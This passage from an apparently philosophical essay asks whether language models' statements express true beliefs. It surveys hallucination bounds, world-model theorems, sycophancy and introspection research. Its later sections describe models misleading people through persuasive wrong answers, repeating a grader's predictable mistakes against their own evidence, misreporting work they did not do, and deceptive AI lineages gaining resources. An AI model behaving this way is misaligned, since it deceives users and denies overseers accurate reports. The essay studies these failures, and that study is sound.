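Even if every statement in the training data were true, a model that learned to predict them would produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by using the model as a judge of whether statements are true. Suppose there are |*V*| valid statements and |*E*| plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They test the judge on a mixture that is half true statements, as common as they are in the training data, and half errors picked at random. If the judge is wrong about a proportion *m* of this mixture, then the proportion of errors in the model's own output is at least

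2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often training text and the model's own output fall among the statements the judge accepts.

The judge can go wrong in two ways:

1. It may accept errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|*E*|, so they will sometimes appear in its output.
2. It may reject true statements. If the ones it rejects make up 30 per cent of the training text, a well-calibrated model gives about 30 per cent of its probability to rejected statements. The true ones can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.

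The formula doubles *m* because each kind of statement makes up half of the mixture. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, since a model with a large *δ* could reduce its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Measurements of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fit this. After pretraining, it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. It was less well calibrated after post-training.

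Kalai and colleagues accept that a system could avoid producing falsehoods if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know". But it would be very bad at predicting text, because people seldom write "I don't know" after "She was born on".

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is easiest to apply to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20 per cent of the statements about birthdays in the training data concern someone whose birthday appears only once. If we had left out any one of these statements, the data would not have contained that person's birthday. We can therefore estimate that about 20 per cent of new statements about birthdays will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data, and the model can only guess those. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

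If *s* is the share of statements that appear once in this way, *N* is the number of statements and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, Kalai and colleagues show that with a probability of at least 99 per cent the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

There are 364 wrong dates for each birthday, so the second term takes off only about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data. If *s* is 20 per cent and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is as follows:

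| Statements in the data | Taken off by the third term | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | No bound |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

So Kalai and colleagues' informal summary, that a model should be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays in such a case, is accurate only for large collections of text. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in the last case would be at most about 20.1 per cent, so the bound could not be much higher.

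The result builds on an earlier one by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or answers of "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative when the training data are too large compared with the number of statements they leave out. Kalai and Vempala had avoided this with a further assumption about how probable the facts are. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods from the claim about how often it must do so, and adds new lower bounds on the rate. The first claim is less interesting, since a model that gives every string of text some probability will eventually produce a falsehood.

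### False output without false belief

A model can state a false birthday without having a false belief about it. If the model has no information about when someone was born, the best prediction gives each date about one chance in 365, which correctly represents the evidence. But when the model generates text, a procedure has to pick one date, and that date will almost always be wrong. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone with a false belief about the date would probably have repeated the same one. A model could therefore meet Dennett's first condition, that beliefs are normally true, even if nearly all its statements on some subject were false.

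A model can also make errors when it has all the information it needs. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It processes words in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues take this to show that the first model was poorly suited to the task. More birthdays or better sources in its training data would not have helped.

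The bound on birthdays also weights each person by how often their birthday comes up, rather than counting everyone equally. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are about ten famous people and 20 are about twenty obscure ones, and the model is right about all the famous people and none of the others. It answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly but is right about only a third of the people.

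## What capable agents must represent correctly

Unlike pretraining, post-training can reward a model for carrying out tasks, and a model with a false picture of its surroundings may fail at them. Its successes may therefore be evidence of what it represents. Several theorems make this precise by replacing Dennett's premise about survival with one about competence. They show that if an agent reaches enough different goals, or copes with enough changes in its surroundings, we can work out from its choices roughly how those surroundings behave.

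### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title were true in its ordinary sense, anything that controlled its surroundings well would have to represent them, whatever its origin.

According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the proof establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, with one action for each state of the environment. The theorem counts this rule as the model, even though the rule may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, a caretaker who has to keep a cellar dark might leave its door shut in all weathers.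 He controls the light perfectly, and his rule would count as a model of the weather even though he does the same thing in sunshine and snow.

The later theorems require success at many different tasks, so that no single action works for all of them.

### Coping with changed circumstances

Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Her records show that rain and low barometer readings go together. This fits both the theory that wet weather pushes the needle down and the theory that a low needle brings wet weather. If a child bends the needle down, the day will be no wetter than usual under the first theory, but it will rain under the second. To decide well after any such interference, she has to act on the right theory.

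In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that the choices of an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment can determine a causal model of that environment. They considered changes that set or shift one feature of the environment without regard to the others, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred and makes one decision. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. If it has no regret under any of these changes, then in almost all such decision problems its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If it has a little regret, they determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

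The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Say that carrying the umbrella costs the woman 1 and getting wet costs her 4, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above a quarter. Now suppose that, with probability *p*, someone seeds the clouds and makes rain certain. If she starts to carry the umbrella when *p* reaches one-sixth, the ordinary chance of rain, *r*, must satisfy

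1/6 + (5/6)*r* = 1/4,

so *r* is 10 per cent. Her choices reveal the figure although she never states it.

The theorem makes a demanding assumption, that the agent does well under every mixture of changes. It also covers only decisions that don't change the agent's surroundings. It applies to taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but not to a move in chess, which changes the board. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan partly removed this second restriction in 2025.

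### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues' own theorem is about agents that act on their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions, each of which leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is fatal and Dennett's argument from survival would not apply.

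A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room and then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes either. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 60 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.

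The proof makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens 80 per cent of the time. The robot must either flash a light or sound a buzzer, then push the door 25 times. If it flashed the light, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times; if it sounded the buzzer, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its first action is effectively a bet on which outcome will occur.

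| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 62% |
| 20 | 58% | 42% |

A perfect robot sounds the buzzer for every *k* up to 19 and flashes the light from 20 onwards. 20 out of 25 is 80 per cent, which is how often the door opens. A robot with a failure rate of 10 per cent has to switch at the same point, because the worse bet in each row has less than nine-tenths of the better bet's chance. A robot could switch at the wrong point only if its failure rate were above about 27 per cent.

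In general, if *P* is the true probability, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the first signal takes another. So 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51, and 250 pushes one of depth 501. With δ at 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| True probability | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
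|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The errors shrink as goals get longer, even for an agent that usually fails. If an agent had only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 5,001, we could still estimate a probability of one half to within about 0.03.

The last row is less reassuring, because an error of 0.021 is twice the probability itself, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Suppose a lift gets stuck on one trip in a hundred. There is a 78 per cent chance that it won't get stuck in 25 trips, so even a perfect agent bets that it won't, just as it would if it thought the lift could never get stuck. Betting on at least one breakdown becomes the better choice only at 69 trips, which takes a goal of depth 139. The rabbit ran from rustles that meant a fox only 5 per cent of the time because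 a fox could kill it. The failure rate in this theorem measures how often the agent fails, but not how bad the failure is. Competence in this sense is therefore weaker evidence than survival that an agent represents rare dangers correctly.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 200, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But these agents had been designed to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but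 how well it works on agents of other designs remains open.

### Agents that look one step ahead

None of this applies to an agent that has to meet all its goals with its next action. To get through one of two doors at the first push, the agent needs to know only which door is more likely to open. It will choose the same door whether the chances are 90 and 60 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent.

Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no limit on any of the probabilities. Any choices it made would also be the best ones in a world where all actions had the same effects, and in that world a given result could have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent might still have an accurate model, but its success would not be evidence of one.

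Pretraining pushes a language model toward accurate probabilities, even though the model predicts only the next piece of text, because its loss depends on the probabilities it gives.

### Limited views and limited memory

Real agents seldom see everything that matters, and they do better at some tasks than others. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the results to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random and do well only on average. In these theorems, the agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a given series of actions.

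Suppose the event has a probability of 80 per cent, and the agent bets the wrong way 4 per cent of the time. Its chance of winning falls from 80 to 77.6 per cent, a loss of 3 per cent of the maximum. An agent with low average losses must therefore usually bet the right way on questions like this. But if the event has a probability of 51 per cent, an agent could bet the wrong way three times in four and still lose only about 3 per cent. Good average performance therefore requires correct judgement only when the probability is far from 50 per cent.

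Even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities an agent is using. A gambler offered even odds will bet on rain whether its chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi described two environments in which the best bet is the same for every possible test, although some of the probabilities differ. To find the probabilities, we have to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries whose chances it knows. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95. If the agent prefers betting on the event to entering any of the eight with the lowest chances, but not the other two, it is treating the event as about 80 per cent likely.

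In both earlier theorems, the agent is told its goal or what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find out for themselves which environment they are in. Suppose a delivery robot works in two office buildings with identical lobbies, and has to turn left for the lift in one and right in the other. If it reached both lobbies with the same information in memory, it would behave the same way in both and go wrong in at least one.

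The theorem also limits how similar the memories can be. Suppose the robot always passes through the lobby, a wrong turn lowers its score by at least 10 points, and in each building it averages within 1 point of the best possible score. Ignoring any discount for delay, it can turn the wrong way at most one time in ten in either building. Someone who could read its memory in the lobby and knew what to look for could therefore identify the building at least 90 per cent of the time.

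The robot need not remember anything else about the buildings. Yamin and colleagues point out that keeping them apart in memory doesn't amount to having an accurate model of either. They do prove that one can reconstruct the effects of the agent's actions from its memory, but they assume that the memory already holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of further goals.

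### From a policy to a belief

These theorems show that we can extract an accurate model from what a capable agent does, but not that the agent believes what the model describes. Richens and colleagues claim that the information is in the agent's policy, the rule that connects its situation and goal with its actions. They do not say whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows or believes.

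Suppose the robot at the door had only a list of the right signal for each value of *k*. We could work out from the list that the door opens 80 per cent of the time. We can also work out from a tree's rings how much rain fell in past years, and nobody thinks the tree has beliefs about rain. Unlike the rings, the list guides what the robot does. But each entry guides only one bet, and nothing in the robot both represents the 80 per cent figure and guides all the bets.

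Lists of this kind soon become unmanageable. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A list of bets on 25 attempts would need 25 entries for each probability, or 50,000 in all, and would not help with any other kind of goal. A system that learns from limited experience and succeeds at goals it has not encountered before is more likely to store something like the 2,000 probabilities and reuse them. This is a good reason to expect states that count as beliefs, but the reason is that storing the probabilities makes learning more efficient. The theorems would also hold for a system that used the list.

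How much the step matters depends on what beliefs are. Dennett could take the step if ascribing accurate beliefs to the agent were the simplest way to predict its choices, but someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations would first have to look inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of their theorem for an agent that chooses well by its own model of the world, whether or not that model is right. The same method then recovers the agent's model. If a robot is convinced that the door opens 30 per cent of the time and bets accordingly, the method recovers the figure of 30 per cent. Consistent choices therefore show what an agent believes, if we assume that it has a model at all, but only success in the real environment shows that those beliefs are true.

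A successful agent can still have undetected errors. Suppose two features of its environment always change together because one causes the other. An agent that predicts both correctly can reach any goal in that environment while being wrong about which is the cause. The mistake shows only when somebody interferes with one of them, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand would show that the needle doesn't control the weather.

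### When best guesses are all correct

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate Richens and Everitt's theorem as a claim about the agent's beliefs. In their version, as an agent comes closer to choosing perfectly under every change, its own model of the environment comes closer to the truth. The original 2024 theorem establishes only that the agent's choices determine an accurate model, so a reader who has doubts about the robot with the list will have the same doubts about this restatement.

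If we accept the restatement, a conclusion close to Dennett's follows for some questions. By Theorem 4.1, if an agent is in a position to guess the answer to a question correctly, then above some level of capability its best guess will always be right. An agent is in this position when its observations single out one answer as the most likely, and that answer is almost always true.

Friedl and colleagues explain the conditions with two football referees who have to judge whether a player is offside. The first trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they make a mistake, so does he, and nobody with his information could have done better. The second has linesmen who are never wrong, but he ignores their reports because he thinks they have been bribed. He has all the information he needs, and goes wrong because he has a false belief about the situation.

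When an agent can guess correctly, an accurate model assigns the true answer a probability of 1. The agent's own model gets closer to the accurate one as its capability increases, so at some point it must assign the true answer a probability above one half. No other answer can then be more likely under its model, so the agent's best guess is the true one. The model may still be fairly poor at that point. If it assigns the true answer a probability of 55 per cent, the guess is right but the confidence is far too low.

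The theorem doesn't establish what the level is, and it has the same restrictions as the 2024 result, including the requirement that the agent be competent under every change. It also doesn't establish how many of the agent's beliefs are true overall. If most questions were like the first referee's, with evidence that sometimes misleads, even a perfectly capable agent would get some of them wrong. Friedl and colleagues also show that an agent whose best guesses are all true may not report them.

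### Success without an accurate model

Some systems perform very well with models that are only partly accurate. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess, Go and video games without being given the rules. It plans with a learned model, which DeepMind trained to predict only what matters for play, such as rewards, good moves and the likely winner. The model does not have to reproduce the board. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues found that such models were poor at evaluating ways of playing unlike those MuZero had learned from, which limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning.

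MuZero doesn't contradict the theorems, because in each game it has only one goal, to score or win. It loses little by being wrong about the results of moves it would never make. The lizard that only laid eggs also had one goal, and it did best with a sense that confused dry soil with wet. If MuZero also had to lose on purpose, or to finish with its king in a chosen corner, the same errors would matter.

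In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that the network had learned to predict orbits without learning the mechanics behind them.

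One reply is that further training tests how readily a network applies what it has learned to a new task, so a failure doesn't prove that the information was absent. I think a better reply is that predicting an orbit doesn't require any view about forces. Johannes Kepler correctly described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network could likewise correctly represent the shape of each orbit and the planet's speed along it while representing nothing about gravity. In Richens and colleagues' sense, this would be an accurate world model for the solar systems the network had encountered, because it would correctly predict each state from the one before.

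If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would swing in to about a third of its present distance, and a year would last about twenty weeks. A network that represented only the Earth's old elliptical orbit would keep predicting that orbit. To handle changes like this, it would need to represent how the Sun's mass affects the Earth's motion, as we would expect from Richens and Everitt's theorem.

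## What training on feedback does to a system's statements

An agent with accurate beliefs may still say things it doesn't believe. Dennett's second condition allows this only as an exception, and he thought evolution guaranteed that the condition holds. But a language model learns to speak through training, so whether its avowals express its beliefs depends largely on what its developers reward.

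### Approval, verdicts and checks

Developers often reward a system for giving answers that people approve of. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, people choose an answer that scores *d* points more than its rival with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so they choose an answer with a one-point lead 73 per cent of the time.

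A grader, which may be a person or another model, has to judge whether an answer is correct rather than whether it is pleasing. Developers can also reward results that a computer checks, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts.

| What earns the reward | When a false statement earns it |
|---|---|
| Approval | People like it |
| A grader's verdict | The grader shares the error or misses it |
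| A passed test | The test does not cover the error |
| A verified proof | The formal statement differs from what the model claims in words |

Only a check gives feedback determined by the thing the statement is about. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes bias in a reward based on a check as a failure to specify the check correctly. A biased reward learned from people's choices may just reflect their preferences.

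Tests can check few of the things people ask models about. No test can determine whether a couple should marry, and tests of a model's code don't check what the model says about the code. If the model writes "I compared several methods and this was the fastest," it gets the same reward whether or not it compared anything.

A reliable check encourages honesty as well as truth. Friedl and colleagues extend their football referee example by rewarding him for every call that an infallible video review upholds. His best policy is then to call whatever he thinks most likely happened, so his calls express his beliefs even when he is wrong.

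### When agreeing pays

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues analyse how rewards can increase it. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* before post-training, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward, then under ideal training the new probability is proportional to

π₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model.

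Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model either agrees or corrects the mistake, and all answers of the same kind earn the same reward.

| Agrees before training | Reward for agreeing, compared with correcting | β | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 point more | 1 | 54% |
| 30% | 1 point more | 2 | 76% |
| 30% | 1 point less | 1 | 14% |
| 1% | 1 point more | 1 | 2.7% |

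The last row shows that a model is much harder to corrupt if it rarely agreed with the mistake initially. The same reward does the most damage where the model was unsure.

The average reward for a type of answer can be a poor predictor of how common that type becomes under strong training. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while 99 per cent of agreeing answers earn nothing and the remaining 1 per cent, which are exceptionally charming, earn 10. Agreeing earns only 0.1 points on average, and under light training (β = 0.1) the model's rate of agreement falls from 30 to 28 per cent. Under stronger training (β = 1) it rises to 97 per cent, because the charming answers now make up most of the output. A developer who saw sycophancy fall under light training could therefore increase it by training harder.

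Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took five reward models that could pick the right answer and measured how often they switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested it. They switched in 22 to 55 per cent of cases on general exam questions and 25 to 87 per cent on school mathematics. A model trained on these reward models' scores would often get a higher reward for repeating the user's mistake.

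Training on approval need not produce sycophancy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in people's choices, and that studies disagree about whether larger models are more sycophantic. It also warns against counting politeness as agreement, since a model can acknowledge a user's view without endorsing it.

### Giving way under pressure

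Some tests challenge the model after it has answered. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. Each answer then met 11 kinds of objection, one of which told the model that it was wrong and should acknowledge its mistake. Because the original answers were all correct, any model that gave in was wrong to do so. The study found that sycophancy can spread through training even on neutral examples, depending on which model produced them, so removing flattery from the training data may not be enough to prevent it.

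An objection can still be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and users object to 80 per cent of its wrong answers but only 20 per cent of its right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right falls from 90 to 69 per cent. The model should become less confident but keep its answer.

A model that gives way to a user could be changing its beliefs or only its statements. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the parts of the network that cause this. When a user states an opinion, information about it reaches the point where the model begins its answer and biases which answer the model retrieves. Disabling the responsible attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text, greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. When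 the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the original, correct answer.

A user's stated opinion may therefore change what the model takes to be true for the moment, in which case its answer is sincere but mistaken. The suppressed answer looks more like a belief that the model still holds but no longer states. One could test which has happened by giving the model a further task that depends on the answer. If it agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia but then books a diplomat's flight to Canberra, it did not believe what it agreed to.

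One remedy is to penalise agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops post-training from increasing sycophancy. In the Sydney example the penalty is one point, which brings the model's rate of agreement back down to its original 30 per cent but no lower. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to remove from reward models the internal signal that separates agreeing from disagreeing. On school mathematics, one model was then sycophantic in 42 per cent of cases instead of 60, but another model's rate rose from 76 to 89 per cent.

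*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt's wording leaned one way or the other. The shift was larger when the wording expressed more commitment. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Having them reason about what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. This works because, unlike mere pressure, a real reason for an answer still holds when the suggestion is reversed.

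### More persuasive without being more correct

A system can win approval by agreeing with people, but also by making wrong answers convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

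If confident, well-organised answers won approval, training would have made them more common whether or not they were right. This could happen without the models intending to mislead anyone. Even so, the person judging the answers can rely less on style, because bad answers now share the style that used to accompany good ones.

### A grader with predictable mistakes

Replacing approval with a careful grader does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 questions about which of two cities is further north. He always picks the colder city, which is the wrong answer for 100 of the pairs. For example, he thinks New York is north of Rome, when it is slightly south. We can compare him with a grader who knows the right answers but marks one question in ten wrongly at random.

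| | Grader who goes by climate | Grader who slips at random |
|---|---|---|
| System that answers truthfully | 90% | about 90% |
| System that predicts the grader | 100% | about 90% |

Training rewards dishonesty when the grader's mistakes are predictable, but not when they are random, because with random mistakes the truth is still the best prediction of what the grader will accept on every question. If the grader wrongly believes that New York is further north, training for higher scores will favour the system that says so, and better training will favour it more reliably.

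Friedl and colleagues call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct. They call an answer honest if the system considers no other answer more probable. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, on some training question, the system's evidence makes one answer most likely to be true and a different one most likely to be judged correct. They prove that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator (Theorem 5.1). A robustly capable system makes the best choice under every change to its environment, and the best choice is the answer the evaluator would judge correct. By the earlier result about capable agents, the system also has an accurate model of the world, so when the evaluator is mistaken in this way, the system gives that answer while considering another more probable.

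The strong assumption about capability matters here because a system that had learned only the cities' temperatures would also score 100 per cent, and its answer about Rome would be an honest mistake. So a high score from a mistaken grader does not by itself show that a system knows better than it says.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who correctly labels pieces of code as sound or faulty during training, but would miss a carefully hidden fault. A system that reports the truth and a system that predicts what the engineer would say give identical answers throughout training. If the training method doesn't favor either of two systems that perform equally well, it may produce either one. The two systems would later give different answers about hidden faults, where the engineer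 most needs help.

This theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, and it gives no probability. Its proof assumes that the two systems earn the same rewards, so it does not apply if something else favours the honest one, such as a preference for simpler networks or feedback based on a system's internal activity. It would be hard to tell in advance which system is simpler. Predicting a grader requires modelling the grader as well as much of the subject, but a rule like "choose the colder city" is simpler than a map.

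Both theorems assume that developers and system divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way. They also assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and honestly rewards whatever he thinks most likely on the basis of it. Real evaluators are worse than this, which makes learnable mistakes more likely. Theorem 5.1 is also restricted to decisions that do not affect the surroundings.

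If the simulator knows the cities' positions, it believes what it says about 900 of the 1,000 pairs. It therefore meets Dennett's condition, since it avows what it believes "more often than not", and most of what it says is true. But the condition limits only how often a speaker is insincere overall, so a speaker can meet it and still be insincere every time a particular subject comes up. For example, a user who asks only about pairs like Rome and New York gets only false answers.

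### Grading that rewards guessing

An answer key with no errors can also lead models to state things they do not believe. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about when someone was born scores higher, on average, by guessing a date than by saying "I don't know", because a wrong date loses no points.

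In 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right when it answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini scores higher than the other model when only right answers count. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per cent and the other model −4 per cent.

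Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model a confidence threshold *t* before a test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the model loses three points for each mistake. If it is right with probability *p*, it gains an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points by answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. The rule rewards a model for saying what it believes and staying silent when it has no belief, provided the answer key is right.

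A guess can also meet one standard of sincerity and fail another. A model that names a date at random is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, as long as it considers no other date more likely. But it fails Dennett's condition, because it does not believe that the person was born on that date. Someone who asks for a birthday and gets a confident answer would probably judge the answer by Dennett's condition.

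### Selection among whole systems

The rewards so far shape one model at a time. Developers also choose which models to keep, and AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which each program designs its descendants and people decide how much computing power those descendants get. That allocation is the program's fitness. In one version, fitness is the sum of two parts,

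*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D,

where *f*_C comes from real capability and *f*_D from deceiving human evaluators.

Suppose two lines of programs are equally capable, with *f*_C at 10, but one also gains 3 from deception. If both lines start at the same size and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive line is 1.3 times as large as the other after one generation and 190 times as large after twenty. Harris proves more generally that if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself, then average capability and average deception both rise to the highest levels any descendant can reach.

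The result holds only if deception gains a program computing power on average. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough that deception lost them computing power instead, the same mathematics implies that deception would disappear. Harris also assumes that capability and deception develop independently and that people never change how they allocate resources. Babblers, by contrast, respond less to a drongo that keeps repeating the same false alarm. Allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement would remove the advantage of deceiving people, though Harris notes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

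In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection by imperfect tests. Each model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a separate value to the world. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but did harm. When test scores were unrelated to value, a quarter of all possible beliefs were deceptive, and selection raised their share to about 35 per cent. When test scores matched value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

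With a more complicated mixture, in which one belief in ten came from a deceptive group, the final deceptive share was about 32 per cent. That figure also counts harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other groups, so it is not directly comparable with the initial 10 per cent. Deception fell significantly without hurting test performance only when evaluators improved and the tests changed along with the models. The simulation does not represent a speaker saying what it does not believe. It shows how selection by a test can preserve harmful traits that score well, which could include a habit of insincere reassurance.

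### Whether a model is an authority on itself

People usually accept what someone says about their own beliefs. Dennett thought evolution "justified" this convention, and he asked what better source there could be. Applying the convention to a trained system requires some other justification, which feedback does not easily provide. Developers can check a statement about Rome's location against a map, but they usually cannot see what the model believes about it, so they cannot reward the model for reporting that belief accurately.

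A speaker may not have to look inward to report a belief about the world. Dennett remarked that it makes no difference whether one asserts something or asserts that one believes it, since both are open to the same challenges. A model asked whether it believes that Rome is north of New York can answer by working out whether Rome is. Its reports of its beliefs will be sincere if its ordinary statements are, and a model that training has made repeat a grader's mistakes will probably say it believes them.

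A model's reports about what is happening inside it require some access to its own states. Jack Lindsey tested for such access at the AI company Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first found the pattern of internal activity that went with a word such as "bread". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before its own words could have revealed it.

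The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and place. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also checked that injections did not just make the model say yes to everything, by asking it unrelated questions whose answer was no. Models with only pretraining often reported thoughts that he had not injected, so post-training seems to have made these reports more reliable, although that was not its aim.

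These results make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose an experimenter injects a thought in half the trials. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, which 100 trials without a false alarm cannot rule out, a report of a thought would be right 87 per cent of the time. If the model reported no thought, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that the experimenter had injected one.

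In another experiment, Lindsey put an odd word into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. But when it accepted the word, the answer was false, because the model had never chosen it.

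In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) repeated the injection test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and also found a success rate of 20 per cent. Performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example to picking the concept from a list. But the model classified injections into four levels of strength with up to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This suggests that it detected a disturbance more reliably than it identified the concept.

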